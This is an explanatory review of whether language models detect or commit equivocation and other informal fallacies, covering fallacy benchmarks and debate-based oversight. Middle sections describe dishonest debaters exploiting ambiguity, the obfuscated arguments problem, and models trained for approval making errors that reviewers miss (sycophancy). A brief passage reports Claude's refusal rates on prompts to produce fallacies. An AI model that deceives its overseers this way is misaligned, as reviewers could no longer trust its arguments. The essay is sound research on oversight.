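# Do language models commit or detect equivocation and other informal fallacies?

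## What equivocation is and what it means for a model to detect or commit it

Equivocation is an error in which a word or phrase changes meaning partway through an argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow from the premises when it does not. Logicians have written about it since Aristotle, and they class it as an informal fallacy, along with the personal attack, the straw man and the slippery slope. People now ask large language models to write, summarise and judge arguments. A model doing this work might catch a change in meaning that a human reader missed, repeat it without comment, or introduce a new one. To tell these outcomes apart in experiments, researchers need a fairly exact definition of equivocation, which is less simple than textbook examples suggest.

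### Formal and informal fallacies

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, Hans Hansen starts from a loose working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it really is. A formal fallacy has a pattern that is invalid whatever its subject, as in "If it rained, the street is wet; it did not rain; so the street is dry." An informal fallacy has its fault in the content or wording, so a reader has to look at what the sentences mean. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), a study of how language models classify fallacies, makes nearly the same distinction and stresses that informal fallacies depend on context in ways that abstract templates miss.

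People who build datasets want a more precise definition. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 200 hand-annotated texts, defines a fallacy as any argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this definition counts "the sun has risen every day so far, so it will rise tomorrow" as a fallacy, although it is a good inference. It also excludes circular reasoning, which is on MAFALDA's list of fallacies, because a conclusion that is already among the premises follows trivially from them. The annotators worked from named types with a template for each, which probably reduced the errors this definition would cause. The models, however, were given the definition in their prompt, with a list of fallacy names but no templates.

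Sourati, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* that finding a fallacy reveals a flaw in one attempt to show that a conclusion is true, but the conclusion may still be true. A model therefore makes an invalid inference of its own if it concludes that a claim is false because an argument for it is fallacious.

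### How an equivocation works

Hansen's stock example of equivocation is roughly this: death is the end of life, and the end of life is happiness, therefore death is happiness. "End" means cessation in the first premise and purpose in the second.

If "end" means "cessation" throughout, the argument is valid, but the second premise is false because happiness is not the cessation of life. If "end" means "purpose" throughout, the argument is still valid, but the first premise is false. Both premises are true if "end" means "cessation" in the first and "purpose" in the second, but then they no longer share a term and the conclusion does not follow. The argument is deceptive because readers interpret each sentence charitably as they reach it, while the repeated word makes the sentences look like a single chain of reasoning.

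Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, thought ambiguity was unavoidable in any language. There are finitely many names but infinitely many things, so one name must have several meanings. People argue using names in place of things, much as they calculate with counters, and unskilled users of counters lose to skilled ones. One of his examples is a proof that evils are good: what needs to be is good, and evils need to be. "Needs to be" can mean either that something is inevitable or that it ought to exist.

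The UFO example in MAFALDA is closer to something a person might write. The argument is that the government has admitted there are many credible reports of UFOs, and therefore aliens have already visited Earth. Helwe and colleagues annotate the first premise as using "UFO" to mean an unidentified flying object (M1) and the second as using it to imply an alien craft (M2). But the word occurs only once in the text, and what they label the second premise is the conclusion. The second use must be in a premise that the writer left out, something like "if there are credible reports of UFOs, aliens have visited Earth". With that premise restored, the readings are as follows.

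| Sense of "UFO" | "There are credible reports of UFOs" | "If so, aliens have visited Earth" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified object in both places | True, on the government's word | False: the object could be a balloon or a sensor fault | Valid, with a false premise |
| Alien craft in both places | Unsupported: the government admitted no such thing | Reasonable | Valid, with an unsupported premise |
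| Unidentified object, then alien craft | True | Reasonable | Conclusion does not follow |

Another reader could reconstruct the argument differently. Perhaps the writer used "UFO" in one sense throughout and believed that unidentified objects are usually alien. In that case the argument has a bad hidden premise but no shift of meaning. Helwe and colleagues accept that such disagreements are often legitimate, and their scoring allows several correct labels for the same passage. A model that gives the "wrong" name for an equivocation may therefore have reconstructed the argument differently, and we can't tell from the label alone whether it did so or made a mistake.

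### Ambiguity without equivocation

Most ambiguous words do no harm to an argument. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, imagines a biology teacher who argues that bats are mammals, that bats fly, and that some mammals therefore fly. Nobody would object, even though "bat" has two meanings and appears twice. If the second premise becomes "bats have handles", the argument equivocates. Stoneham shows that a common explanation for this, that no single reading of "bat" makes both premises true, is incomplete. If the teacher had said that bats swim, and no bats do, then no reading would make both premises true, but the teacher would only have got a fact wrong.

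According to Stoneham, someone equivocates when there is no single reading of their argument on which they have reasons for all the premises. He concludes that equivocation is a defect in an argument's support, not its logic. This is a minority view, since textbooks traditionally treat equivocation as a non sequitur. He gives the example of an argument that socialism is mistaken because it presupposes equality, which is impossible because people unavoidably differ. "Equality" could mean uniform outcomes or equal treatment. Stoneham writes that one cannot tell whether the argument switches between these meanings just by looking at it. One has to find out why the person believes each premise. His account also covers the UFO case because it doesn't require the word to appear twice. A single claim can equivocate if the writer means it in one sense but has evidence for it only in the other.

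This differs greatly from the example of equivocation that Sourati and colleagues give, in which a man excuses himself for running from an officer who told him to freeze by saying it was too hot to be freezing. Anyone can see the error without knowing the man's reasons, so good performance on jokes of that kind would be weak evidence that a model can detect equivocation on "equality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately noticed that spotting a fallacy of ambiguity takes knowledge of the subject matter as well as of logic. Hansen (2024), in *Notes to Fallacies*, records that Whately appended some fifty pages on thirty or more words he considered especially liable to ambiguous use.

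A change of sense is also harmless when no inference depends on the term keeping the same sense. An economist can write about the bank of a river in one paragraph and a central bank in the next without equivocating. The working definition is therefore that an argument equivocates when it uses one term in two senses and its conclusion depends on the senses being the same.

A vague word such as "bald" has one meaning with no sharp boundary, while an ambiguous word such as "bat" has two meanings that are each reasonably sharp. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* treats the two as distinct kinds of uncertainty and locates vagueness in the actual meaning of a particular term. Words can also be merely general. "Aunt" does not specify which side of the family, but that does not give it two senses. Adam Sennet's *Ambiguity* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes tests that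 linguists use to sort these cases. One test is whether a sentence can both apply a word to something and deny it without contradiction. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true, if awkward, whereas "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot. Another test is to apply a single occurrence of a word to two things at once. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a pun because colours are light as opposed to dark and feathers are light as opposed to heavy.

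The tests work well on words like these but become unreliable when the senses are close together, as they tend to be in serious arguments. An over-eager critic, human or machine, can also find a second meaning in almost anything. Sennet quotes Saul Kripke's complaint that positing ambiguities is "the lazy man's approach in philosophy", a way to escape any counterexample by claiming that a key word has a special sense.

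Both risks can arise in arguments about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because the central words have overlapping everyday and technical senses. "Optimise" can describe what a training procedure does to a model or what the model does when it plans. A "goal" can be a conscious aim, a training target or a pattern in behaviour. "Deceive" may or may not require an intention to mislead.

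Political scientists use "equivocation" in an unrelated sense, to mean giving evasive answers. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in a shared competition for language-processing systems, cites work in that tradition which found that politicians give clear replies to only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews. According to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), systems in the competition had to sort answers from US presidential interviews between 2006 and 2023 into three levels of clarity and nine types of reply, including dodging, deflection and claiming ignorance. An evasive answer need not contain an argument, so a high score on this task is not evidence that a system can detect the fallacy of equivocation.

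### Four abilities that come apart

Aristotle expected a person who knows a subject to avoid fallacies in it and to expose anyone who commits them. For language models, it helps to separate four abilities, and the UFO argument can serve as a test of each.

Detection is the easiest task to set up. The experimenter shows the model an argument and asks whether it contains a fallacy. Sourati and colleagues distinguish this yes-or-no question from classification, which means identifying the kind of fallacy. A model can detect fallacies well but classify them badly, and that would be good enough for many purposes, such as helping an editor who only wants to know which paragraph to reread.

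In a test of unprompted recognition, the prompt does not mention fallacies. The experimenter might ask the model to summarize the UFO argument or make it more concise, then check whether the model remarks on the gap. This is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely ask for a fallacy check on an argument they already find convincing. However, a model that does not mention an equivocation may have missed it, or may have noticed it and complied with the request anyway. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) illustrates this difficulty, although it studies faulty instructions rather than fallacies, in models that handle both images and text. It had the models write out their reasoning separately from their answer and scored each part. In some cases the reasoning clearly identified a contradiction in the request, but the answer still went along with it.

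Resistance means keeping a correct answer under pressure. The model first replies that there is no good evidence of alien visits, then reads the UFO argument, and the experimenter asks again. Helwe and colleagues mention a benchmark of this type, LOGICOM, which tests how well models resist fallacies in a debate. A model can keep its answer without understanding the fallacy. One that never changed its mind would score perfectly but be useless in a discussion, so a fair test also needs good arguments that should change the model's answer.

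A final question is whether a model avoids equivocation in its own arguments. Testing this requires text that the model wrote while trying to reason well, rather than fallacies it was asked to produce. *DeflectBench* (2026) prompted four models to deflect using fallacies such as the personal attack and the red herring, and the results depended heavily on whether the models were willing to comply. Claude refused 43.8% of the prompts that named a fallacy and 69.8% of those that asked for a deflection without naming one. These refusal rates don't measure how often Claude reasons fallaciously when it is trying to be helpful.

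There is no strong reason to expect the four to rise together. Many people can define equivocation in an exam and still commit it, and a model could recite Hansen's definition and still write an essay whose argument switches between two senses of "goal".

### Measuring detection

The share of fallacies a model detects cannot be the only measure of its performance, because a model that labeled every passage fallacious would detect them all. For example, if 20 passages in a hypothetical set of 100 contained equivocation, a model that labeled all 100 as equivocation would detect all 20 but wrongly flag the other 80.

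| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage equivocates | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Passage is sound | 24 | 56 | 80 |

If a model checks 100 passages, 20 of which equivocate, and flags 40, 16 of them correctly, its recall is 80%, the share of real equivocations it flags (16 of 20). Its precision is 40%, the share of its flags that are right (16 of 40). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.53, and is low if either one is low. The false positive rate is 30%, the share of sound passages wrongly flagged (24 of 80). Accuracy is 72%, but it is a poor guide because a model that never flagged anything would score 80%.

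F1 does not count the 56 sound passages that the model rightly left alone, so a reader who has only the F1 score cannot work out the false positive rate. Precision depends on how common the error is in the test material. In MAFALDA, 137 of the 200 texts contain a fallacy. A model with the recall and false positive rate above, judging whole texts from a collection with that mix, would have a precision of about 85%. If the same model judged a book in which 50 of 1,000 passages equivocate, it would flag 40 of them along with 285 sound ones, a precision of about 12%. The model would be no worse, but its user would have to dismiss about seven false alarms for every real case. Helwe and colleagues warn against using models trained for this task to flag text as fallacious unless a person checks the result.

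## Three views on using models to check arguments

A writer can ask a language model whether an essay equivocates, but people who have thought about this disagree about how much it will help. Some think models can become useful checkers, because finding a flaw is often easier than writing a sound argument. Others think models will mainly add to the confusion, because they learn to write what readers approve of, and readers often approve of unsound arguments. A more modest view is that a model helps only as an assistant, when people ask it to look for a particular kind of error and judge for themselves whatever it flags.

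Almost nobody in this dispute discusses equivocation by name. The arguments are about flaws in general or about automating all of alignment research, so the implications of each view for equivocation are partly a reconstruction. The main exception is a group at OpenAI that ran debates about physics puzzles in 2019 and repeatedly encountered terms that shifted in meaning.

### Checking as the easier job

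In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras borrow a general principle from computational complexity theory: "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one." For example, a finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. If this principle also holds for arguments, people could supervise the work of models much more capable than themselves.

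*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method based on a related idea. Two copies of a model answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one copy might say Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first copy objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports without the debate. A bad answer has a weak point, and an opponent of equal ability has an incentive to look for it, because showing a flaw in one of the other side's arguments is enough to win.

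Irving and colleagues explain the power of the method with an analogy. Let H be a judge who can quickly decide whether a statement is true. Without help, the judge can answer only the questions q that H(q) settles directly. If a model supplies evidence x, the judge can also settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), where the evidence is hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent who may give any reply y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which is true if some case survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this only an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

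The same notation helps with equivocation, although Irving and colleagues don't apply it that way. Evidence that an argument equivocates fits in a few lines: the term, the two passages, the two senses, and the step that needs the senses to match. A reader can check this quickly, even if finding it would have taken much longer. There is no such short evidence that an argument does *not* equivocate, because that claim covers every term and every pair of uses. A user can therefore check a model's report of equivocation but has to take a report of none on trust. Debate partly addresses this problem. If a second model that is rewarded for finding a flaw also finds none, the user has somewhat better grounds for confidence.

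A simpler proposal does without the contest. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used examples written by people to train models to criticise answers, mostly summaries of a passage. A single model was trained to write answers, say whether an answer had flaws, describe a flaw, and judge whether a critique was valid and helpful. The researchers therefore expected the critic to have the same knowledge as the writer. They worried in particular that a model might detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why, which would make it a poor assistant. For example, if an essay on AI goals uses "goal" in two senses, a low score is not much use unless the model can also identify that word as the problem.

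"Checking is easier than producing" can mean several different things. The sudoku comparison is between finding a solution and confirming it. Irving and colleagues compare two equally strong players arguing before a judge, where one player has to defend a falsehood. Saunders and colleagues' key assumption is that humans find it easier to judge a critique than to judge the original answer, just as it is easier to confirm a bug than to find one. All of these claims could be true even if models were bad at finding equivocations, because finding a flaw is itself a search, and only the last step, confirming the flaw, is clearly easy.

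Supporters also have practical reasons. A model can check the last page of a long report as carefully as the first. A human editor would find it tedious to check every sentence of a book against Whately's list of words liable to ambiguous use, but a model could do it overnight. Researchers who collect expert ratings of critiques add that, in philosophy and similar fields, it is easier to judge whether an objection damages a particular position than whether the position is true. People could then grade critique, and so improve it, on questions whose answers nobody can look up. These researchers also argue that once models can do expert-level work on reducing AI risk, their output might far exceed what people write unaided, so it matters whether models learn to reason well about such questions before they acquire more dangerous abilities.

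### What happened when the terms shifted

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes OpenAI's 2019 work, in which human experts stood in for capable AI systems. One expert defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, another defended a wrong one, and a judge without their expertise had to choose. The dishonest debater could often take an ambiguous claim X and argue that X is true, X implies Y, and therefore Y is true. X was true on one reading but implied Y only on another, on which it was false. If the opponent objected that X was false, the dishonest debater claimed to have meant the first reading, and if the opponent objected that X did not imply Y, the second. The UFO argument has the same flaw, but here the arguer is present and can choose a meaning after hearing the objection.

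One debate was about a puzzle involving an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice that remains, whose displacement does increase, or the ice and air together, whose displacement does not. Barnes and colleagues call this equivocation. The judge could not rule against a debater just for being ambiguous, because arguments were limited to 250 characters and the honest debater was often ambiguous too.

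A toy case from the same work shows more exactly how the trick works. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A debater who claims there are five can say that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If "between" includes the endpoints, both counts are right, but 5 is counted twice, so the total is wrong. If the second range leaves out 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second count is wrong.

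Barnes and colleagues proposed cross-examination as a remedy. The honest debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before it could know which step would be attacked. If asked, the copy must say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. A consistent answer exposes the flaw in one of the two steps, and the honest debater can show inconsistent answers to the judge. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. The method suits models particularly well because a developer can copy a model but not a person. An editor could still use part of it by asking an author to define a term before saying which sentence is in doubt.

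Cross-examination does not deal with every bad argument. Barnes and colleagues thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it, but a separate difficulty turned out to be worse. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, calls it the obfuscated arguments problem. According to the summary that opens BlueDot Narrated's audio edition of the post, a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater may be sure that something is wrong but unable to say where. For such arguments, refuting a lie is harder than telling one, and the central claim of the debate proposal fails.

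### Why models might add to the confusion

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two questions about debate that anticipated much of the later doubt. The first was whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. The second was whether people can judge a debate accurately if the debaters are more skilled than the judges at persuasion and deception.

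Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) distinguishes conceptual research from other research by how people evaluate it. In some areas, they check whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, experiments and mathematics limit which claims people can defend. In conceptual research, people rely mainly on "just thinking about it" and arguing, and they can't look up the answer afterwards. Relativity was a great conceptual advance but doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, since physicists could test it. Philosophy, futurism and some political debate do count, as does part of alignment research, such as clarifying what agency is or criticising a safety plan that nobody can yet try. Carlsmith thinks humanity's record of evaluating such work is fairly weak, and he cites the persistent disagreement in these fields.

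If readers' judgement is the only test of a model's work, it is also the only thing to train the model on. The model may then produce work that exploits the biases and gaps in that judgement, which Carlsmith calls sycophancy. Human researchers have biased readers too, but their colleagues usually have other evidence that they are trying to get things right. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes Bob's detailed alibi partly because Bob couldn't invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. A reader who takes polish as a sign of careful thought makes a similar inference, but a model can produce polished text without careful thought.

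Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) take the argument further in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which is about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal. They argue that training for approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the model has no hidden aim. They don't discuss equivocation, but a made-up example shows how their argument would apply to it. Suppose that, of 100 flawed drafts, 50 contain a factual mistake and 50 a shift of meaning, and that reviewers catch 45 of the factual mistakes but only 20 of the shifts. The drafts that pass contain 5 factual mistakes and 30 shifts, so equivocation has gone from half of the flaws to about 86%, and training on the approved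 drafts would reward it.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons that apply as much to models that check arguments as to models that write them. Models may make mistakes so unlike human ones that reviewers don't think to look for them. Models that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes, so approval from ten copies is much weaker evidence than approval from ten independent reviewers. Models can also produce so much that reviewers tire and hurry. On debate, Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine many uncertain findings that depend on shared assumptions. The group, which includes Irving, still wants better methods of this kind.

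Routine editing for fluency may also hide shifts of meaning, although none of these authors makes this point. Suppose a draft calls one thing a model's "training target" and another its "aim", and the writer asks a language model to make the terminology consistent. If it replaces both terms with "goal", readers lose their only warning that the two things are different. The text reads better, but a gap in the argument that used to be visible now looks like an inference.

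In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, checking one step of a proof. Without knowing what a functor is, the judge can see that if the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and if forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, then the free functor is unique. This check depends on mathematicians defining their terms and sticking to them. If "unique" changed meaning from one line to the next, a judge who followed only the pattern of the argument would be unlikely to notice. Irving and colleagues themselves ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

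Wei Dai, a computer engineer, is probably the gloomiest of these writers. The introduction to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* says he is known for work on cryptography, AI safety and metaphilosophy, roughly the study of how philosophy works. His concern goes back at least to his *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). On the Effective Altruism Forum, he warns that AI could be "differentially bad at philosophy", partly because training needs either huge amounts of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy has neither. He thinks AI might even slow philosophy down in absolute terms, citing how good models would be at producing plausible material. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a related point, that people can ultimately use revenue to tell whether AI has become more capable but have only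 fallible human judgement to tell whether it is aligned.

Carlsmith does not fully hold this view. He thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He replies that analytic philosophers often agree on what counts as a forceful objection even when they disagree about the conclusion, and that the immediate aim is to match the best human experts, who also make mistakes. He already finds models helpful as "thought partners". He also suggests that researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help improves their judgement. This method suits equivocation well because the experimenter knows exactly where the meaning changes. But it doesn't fully answer Bowkis and colleagues, because people can plant only mistakes they can think of.

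### Flags for a person to judge

No source sets out the assistant view as a position on equivocation, so this account is a reconstruction. The nearest statement comes from *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate between AI systems. The speaker hopes that whenever people rely on an answer, a human will have fully understood why it is correct, and says "we're just using it as a tool to get there". The focus on debate puts the talk closer to the checker view, but its condition for relying on an answer fits the assistant view. Similarly, in Saunders and colleagues' work, the model proposed flaws and a person decided whether they were real. Helwe and colleagues' warning against flagging text as fallacious without a human check is also consistent with the assistant view.

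The best argument for this view comes from the nature of equivocation. If Stoneham is right, the text alone may not show whether the argument about socialism and "equality" equivocates. A model can identify two senses of "equality" and point out that the argument would fail if the author switched between them. The author, or an editor who can ask the author, has to settle whether that happened. A false flag also does less harm than a false verdict that nobody examines, because the flag wastes a few minutes while the verdict can get a good argument rejected or a bad one accepted. When a model flags nothing, it gives no evidence for a reader to check, so the assistant view gives that result no weight.

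A sceptic will doubt that the user can judge a model's flags well, since the person judging a flag is often the one who missed the equivocation. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. An author looking at flags on their own essay is particularly prone to it. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges or training people to judge better, which would help but takes time. A user who has dismissed several false flags may also soon dismiss a real one without reading it. Training models for approval can make the flags worse too, if the models learn to raise objections that sound clever to the people rating them.

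### What the disagreement turns on

Detection on request matters most to the two hopeful views. If models can't distinguish equivocating arguments from sound ones when asked, with a tolerable false positive rate, a checker will have no useful findings to report or for a person to judge. Good results would not refute the pessimists, who mostly worry about errors that are harder to see than those in a test set.

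Detecting equivocation seems to require the narrower ability to recognize double meanings. If a model labels textbook equivocations correctly but can't identify the two senses of a word in an unfamiliar sentence, it has probably learned what textbook examples look like.

On the assistant view, models need to be prompted to check for fallacies because they are likely to miss them otherwise, and likely to abandon correct answers when someone uses a fallacy to argue against them. This prompting would be unnecessary if models reliably pointed out a term that changed meaning in an essay they were summarising, and kept a correct answer when someone used such a change to argue against it. Failure at these tasks would be a problem for anyone who wants models to do research with little supervision, but would matter less to someone who wants a model to read a finished draft.

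Pessimists predict that models will equivocate in arguments meant to be sound, mostly where readers don't notice. If a model checking an argument misses the same shifts in meaning that it makes when writing, using a second copy to check the first would offer little protection.

The debate proposal and its critics disagree most directly about how easily unsound arguments can persuade judges. If judges find honest arguments easier to believe than equally polished dishonest ones, then refuting lies is easier than lying convincingly, at least for those judges and topics. If polish sways judges more than soundness does, more capable models will make unsound arguments more persuasive, and the person in the assistant view will be exposed to them too.

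How useful the other answers are depends partly on whether test results transfer to alignment arguments. Most tests use short passages, and an outsider can often see what is wrong with them. An alignment essay may use "goal" forty times in senses that its author has never separated, and specialists may disagree about whether the argument needs the word to mean the same thing each time.

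## Whether models can identify fallacies when asked to look

Most tests of how well models find fallacies don't measure false alarms. Researchers give a model a text that they know contains a fallacy and ask which fallacy it is, so the model has no chance to flag a sound argument. The SmartyPat-Bench benchmark also includes sentences without fallacies. The nine models tested on it caught nearly every fallacy, but the published scores imply that the best model wrongly flagged about one in seven of the fallacy-free sentences, and the worst more than one in three.

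### From quiz questions to 232 types

In 2022, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released LOGIC, the dataset that most later work builds on. According to *Beyond Logical Forms*, it has 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly short statements and dialogues from quiz and study websites. The people who wrote them wanted students to recognise each fallacy, so the examples are probably easier to identify than the fallacies an editor would meet. Every example contains a fallacy, so LOGIC scores measure how well a model classifies fallacies but not how often it reports one in an argument that has none.

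Jin and colleagues also built a classifier that replaces an argument's content words with placeholders and compares the resulting structure with a standard form for each fallacy. This works well when a student concludes that her necklace makes her pass exams because she always passes when she wears it, since the reasoning is just as bad with placeholders for the necklace and the exams. But the method works badly for equivocation. Hansen's argument that death is happiness becomes "A is B, B is C, so A is C", which is valid. The argument's mistake is to treat two uses of "the end of life" as the same thing, and replacing both with B repeats that mistake. A method that uses only structure should therefore do worse on equivocation than on most other fallacies.

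Helwe and colleagues built MAFALDA in 2023 from several earlier collections, including LOGIC, and found 260 fallacies in the 200 texts they annotated. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested seven language models on LOGIC, MAFALDA and five other datasets, without any training examples. It scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each type of fallacy, so that rare types count as much as common ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored about 50 on LOGIC and between 49 and 53 on MAFALDA, depending on the prompt.

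Pan and colleagues trained T5, an older and much smaller model, on the same kind of data. The best version scored 65 on LOGIC, well ahead of GPT-4. But no version scored above 36 on MAFALDA, which they had left out of the training data. T5 had probably learned what fallacies look like in particular datasets. A high score from a model trained on quiz examples is therefore poor evidence that it would find the same fallacies in an essay.

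The same study compared seven ways of prompting. The prompt with the worst average rank had the model extract the premises and the conclusion and then judge whether the premises entail the conclusion, a test that follows MAFALDA's definition of a fallacy. The prompt with the best average rank had the model first restate or summarise the text, then consider whether it was reasonable or potentially fallacious, and only then name a type of fallacy. The average ranks were fairly close (4.1 for the best and 5.8 for the worst, where 1 would mean first place every time), so the choice of prompt matters less than one might expect.

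FALLACIES, a dataset that Ruixin Hong and colleagues published in 2024, covers 232 types of fallacy. The best model they tested averaged only about 34%, according to *Follow My Lead* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Guessing would score less than half a percent, but 34% is still far below the scores on LOGIC. Some of the difference comes from overlapping labels. FALLACIES lists both appeal to emotion and appeal to anger, which is a kind of appeal to emotion, so a model can describe an argument correctly and still be marked wrong. Helwe and colleagues also object that the dataset consists of toy examples written by GPT-4.

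None of this shows whether equivocation is harder for models to identify than other fallacies. Hong and colleagues compared formal with informal fallacies, but later papers summarise the result in opposite ways. *Beyond Logical Forms* reports that models had more trouble with the formal ones, while Wang and colleagues report more trouble with the informal ones.

### How far people agree on the labels

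A model can only be as accurate as the labels researchers score it against. Annotators disagree fairly often about fallacies, and researchers usually report their agreement using a statistic that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa, for example, is (p − c) ÷ (1 − c), where p is the share of items on which two annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Helwe and colleagues collected such figures from earlier projects. The projects used different statistics, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but in each case 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

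| Material | What the annotators looked for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on a Reddit debating forum | Personal attacks only | 0.79 |
| Reddit comments | One named fallacy at a time | 0.52 overall, 0.38 to 0.64 by type |
| US political debates | Several types of fallacy | 0.46 to 0.60 |
| News articles | Passages that use propaganda techniques | 0.26, or 0.60 after discussion |

Annotators agree well when they look for one conspicuous fallacy, but only moderately when they choose among several. None of these figures is for equivocation alone. Agreement on equivocation may well be lower than on personal attacks, because annotators have to agree on what an author meant by a word, while an insult is usually explicit.

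As with the UFO argument, two annotators can disagree without either being wrong. Helwe and colleagues give the example of an argument that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will win the next one. An annotator who thinks the first win has no effect on the second will call this false causality. Another may think the first win helps by making the candidate better known, and will call the argument causal oversimplification because it ignores every other factor. The label can also depend on background knowledge. A warning to use disinfectant or catch Covid-19 is sensible advice to some people, but an appeal to fear to anyone who believes that the disease doesn't spread through surfaces.

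There is some evidence that models make "mistakes" of the same kind. *Beyond Logical Forms* had o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, list the five fallacy patterns that best matched each LOGIC example. The first choice belonged to the correct type 66.7% of the time, at least one of the first two did 75.1% of the time, and at least one of the five did 88.5% of the time. In one example, a doctor defended a treatment because it had long been standard practice in the department. The model's first choice was an appeal to popularity, which a person could easily have chosen too, and its second was the official answer, irrelevant authority.

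Misnaming a fallacy matters little to an editor who only wants to find the flawed passage. Equivocation is a partial exception, because an author who knows the problem is equivocation knows to find the word whose meaning shifts and define it.

### Prompting methods

Two groups have tried to improve classification without training a new model. The first method, in *Follow My Lead*, replaces each definition in FALLACIES with a series of yes-or-no questions. For the accent fallacy, in which someone changes a statement's meaning by stressing a different word, the model answers whether there is an original statement, whether it has an emphasis, whether the emphasis has moved, and whether the move changes the meaning. If every answer matches the answer key, the model gives that label.

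Wang and colleagues tested this on one statement for each of the 232 fallacy types. A second version added a graph linking fallacies that models often confuse, so that a model that had chosen one type would also check the types linked to it.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 42.2% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 55.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% |
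| Questions and graph | 62.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The questions alone helped Claude and hurt the other two models. Adding the graph helped all three, but Wang and colleagues had built it from the errors that models made on the same 232 statements in the first round. The graph therefore gave the models hints about the test, and the bottom row probably overstates how well they would do on new arguments. The study also has only one statement per type, which is too few for a meaningful score on equivocation.

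Wang and colleagues also had the models choose first between formal and informal fallacies, then among broad families such as ambiguity and irrelevance, and finally among the types within a family. Accuracy fell to about 25%. The models usually went wrong at the second step and rarely went back, although the prompt allowed it, so a model that had classified an equivocation as "irrelevance" would probably not have corrected the mistake. Asking each question in a separate query raised accuracy from about 55% to 67% on a subset of 27 examples, but it took two days. It took that long mostly because there were 232 types to check, whereas someone interested only in equivocation would need to check just one.

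The second method, in *Beyond Logical Forms*, has language models work out the typical patterns of each fallacy from examples. One model explains why each LOGIC training example is fallacious. Another reads the examples and explanations for each type of fallacy and extracts three to six patterns, which keep telltale phrases and replace the rest with variables. One pattern for appeals to ignorance is roughly "P is true because nobody has disproved it". The researchers then put the patterns into the prompt.

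All six models improved on LOGIC, by 6 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 62.7% to 73.2% and o4-mini from 61.7% to 72.2%. The patterns did not transfer well to US election debates, where o4-mini scored 67.3% without them and 65.5% with them. Both scores are only slightly above the 62.5% a model would get by always answering "emotional language". The score rose to 74.1% with patterns extracted from the debates themselves, and to 81.7% when the model was shown the most similar labelled example of each type. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling a model what fallacies look like in the material it will read.

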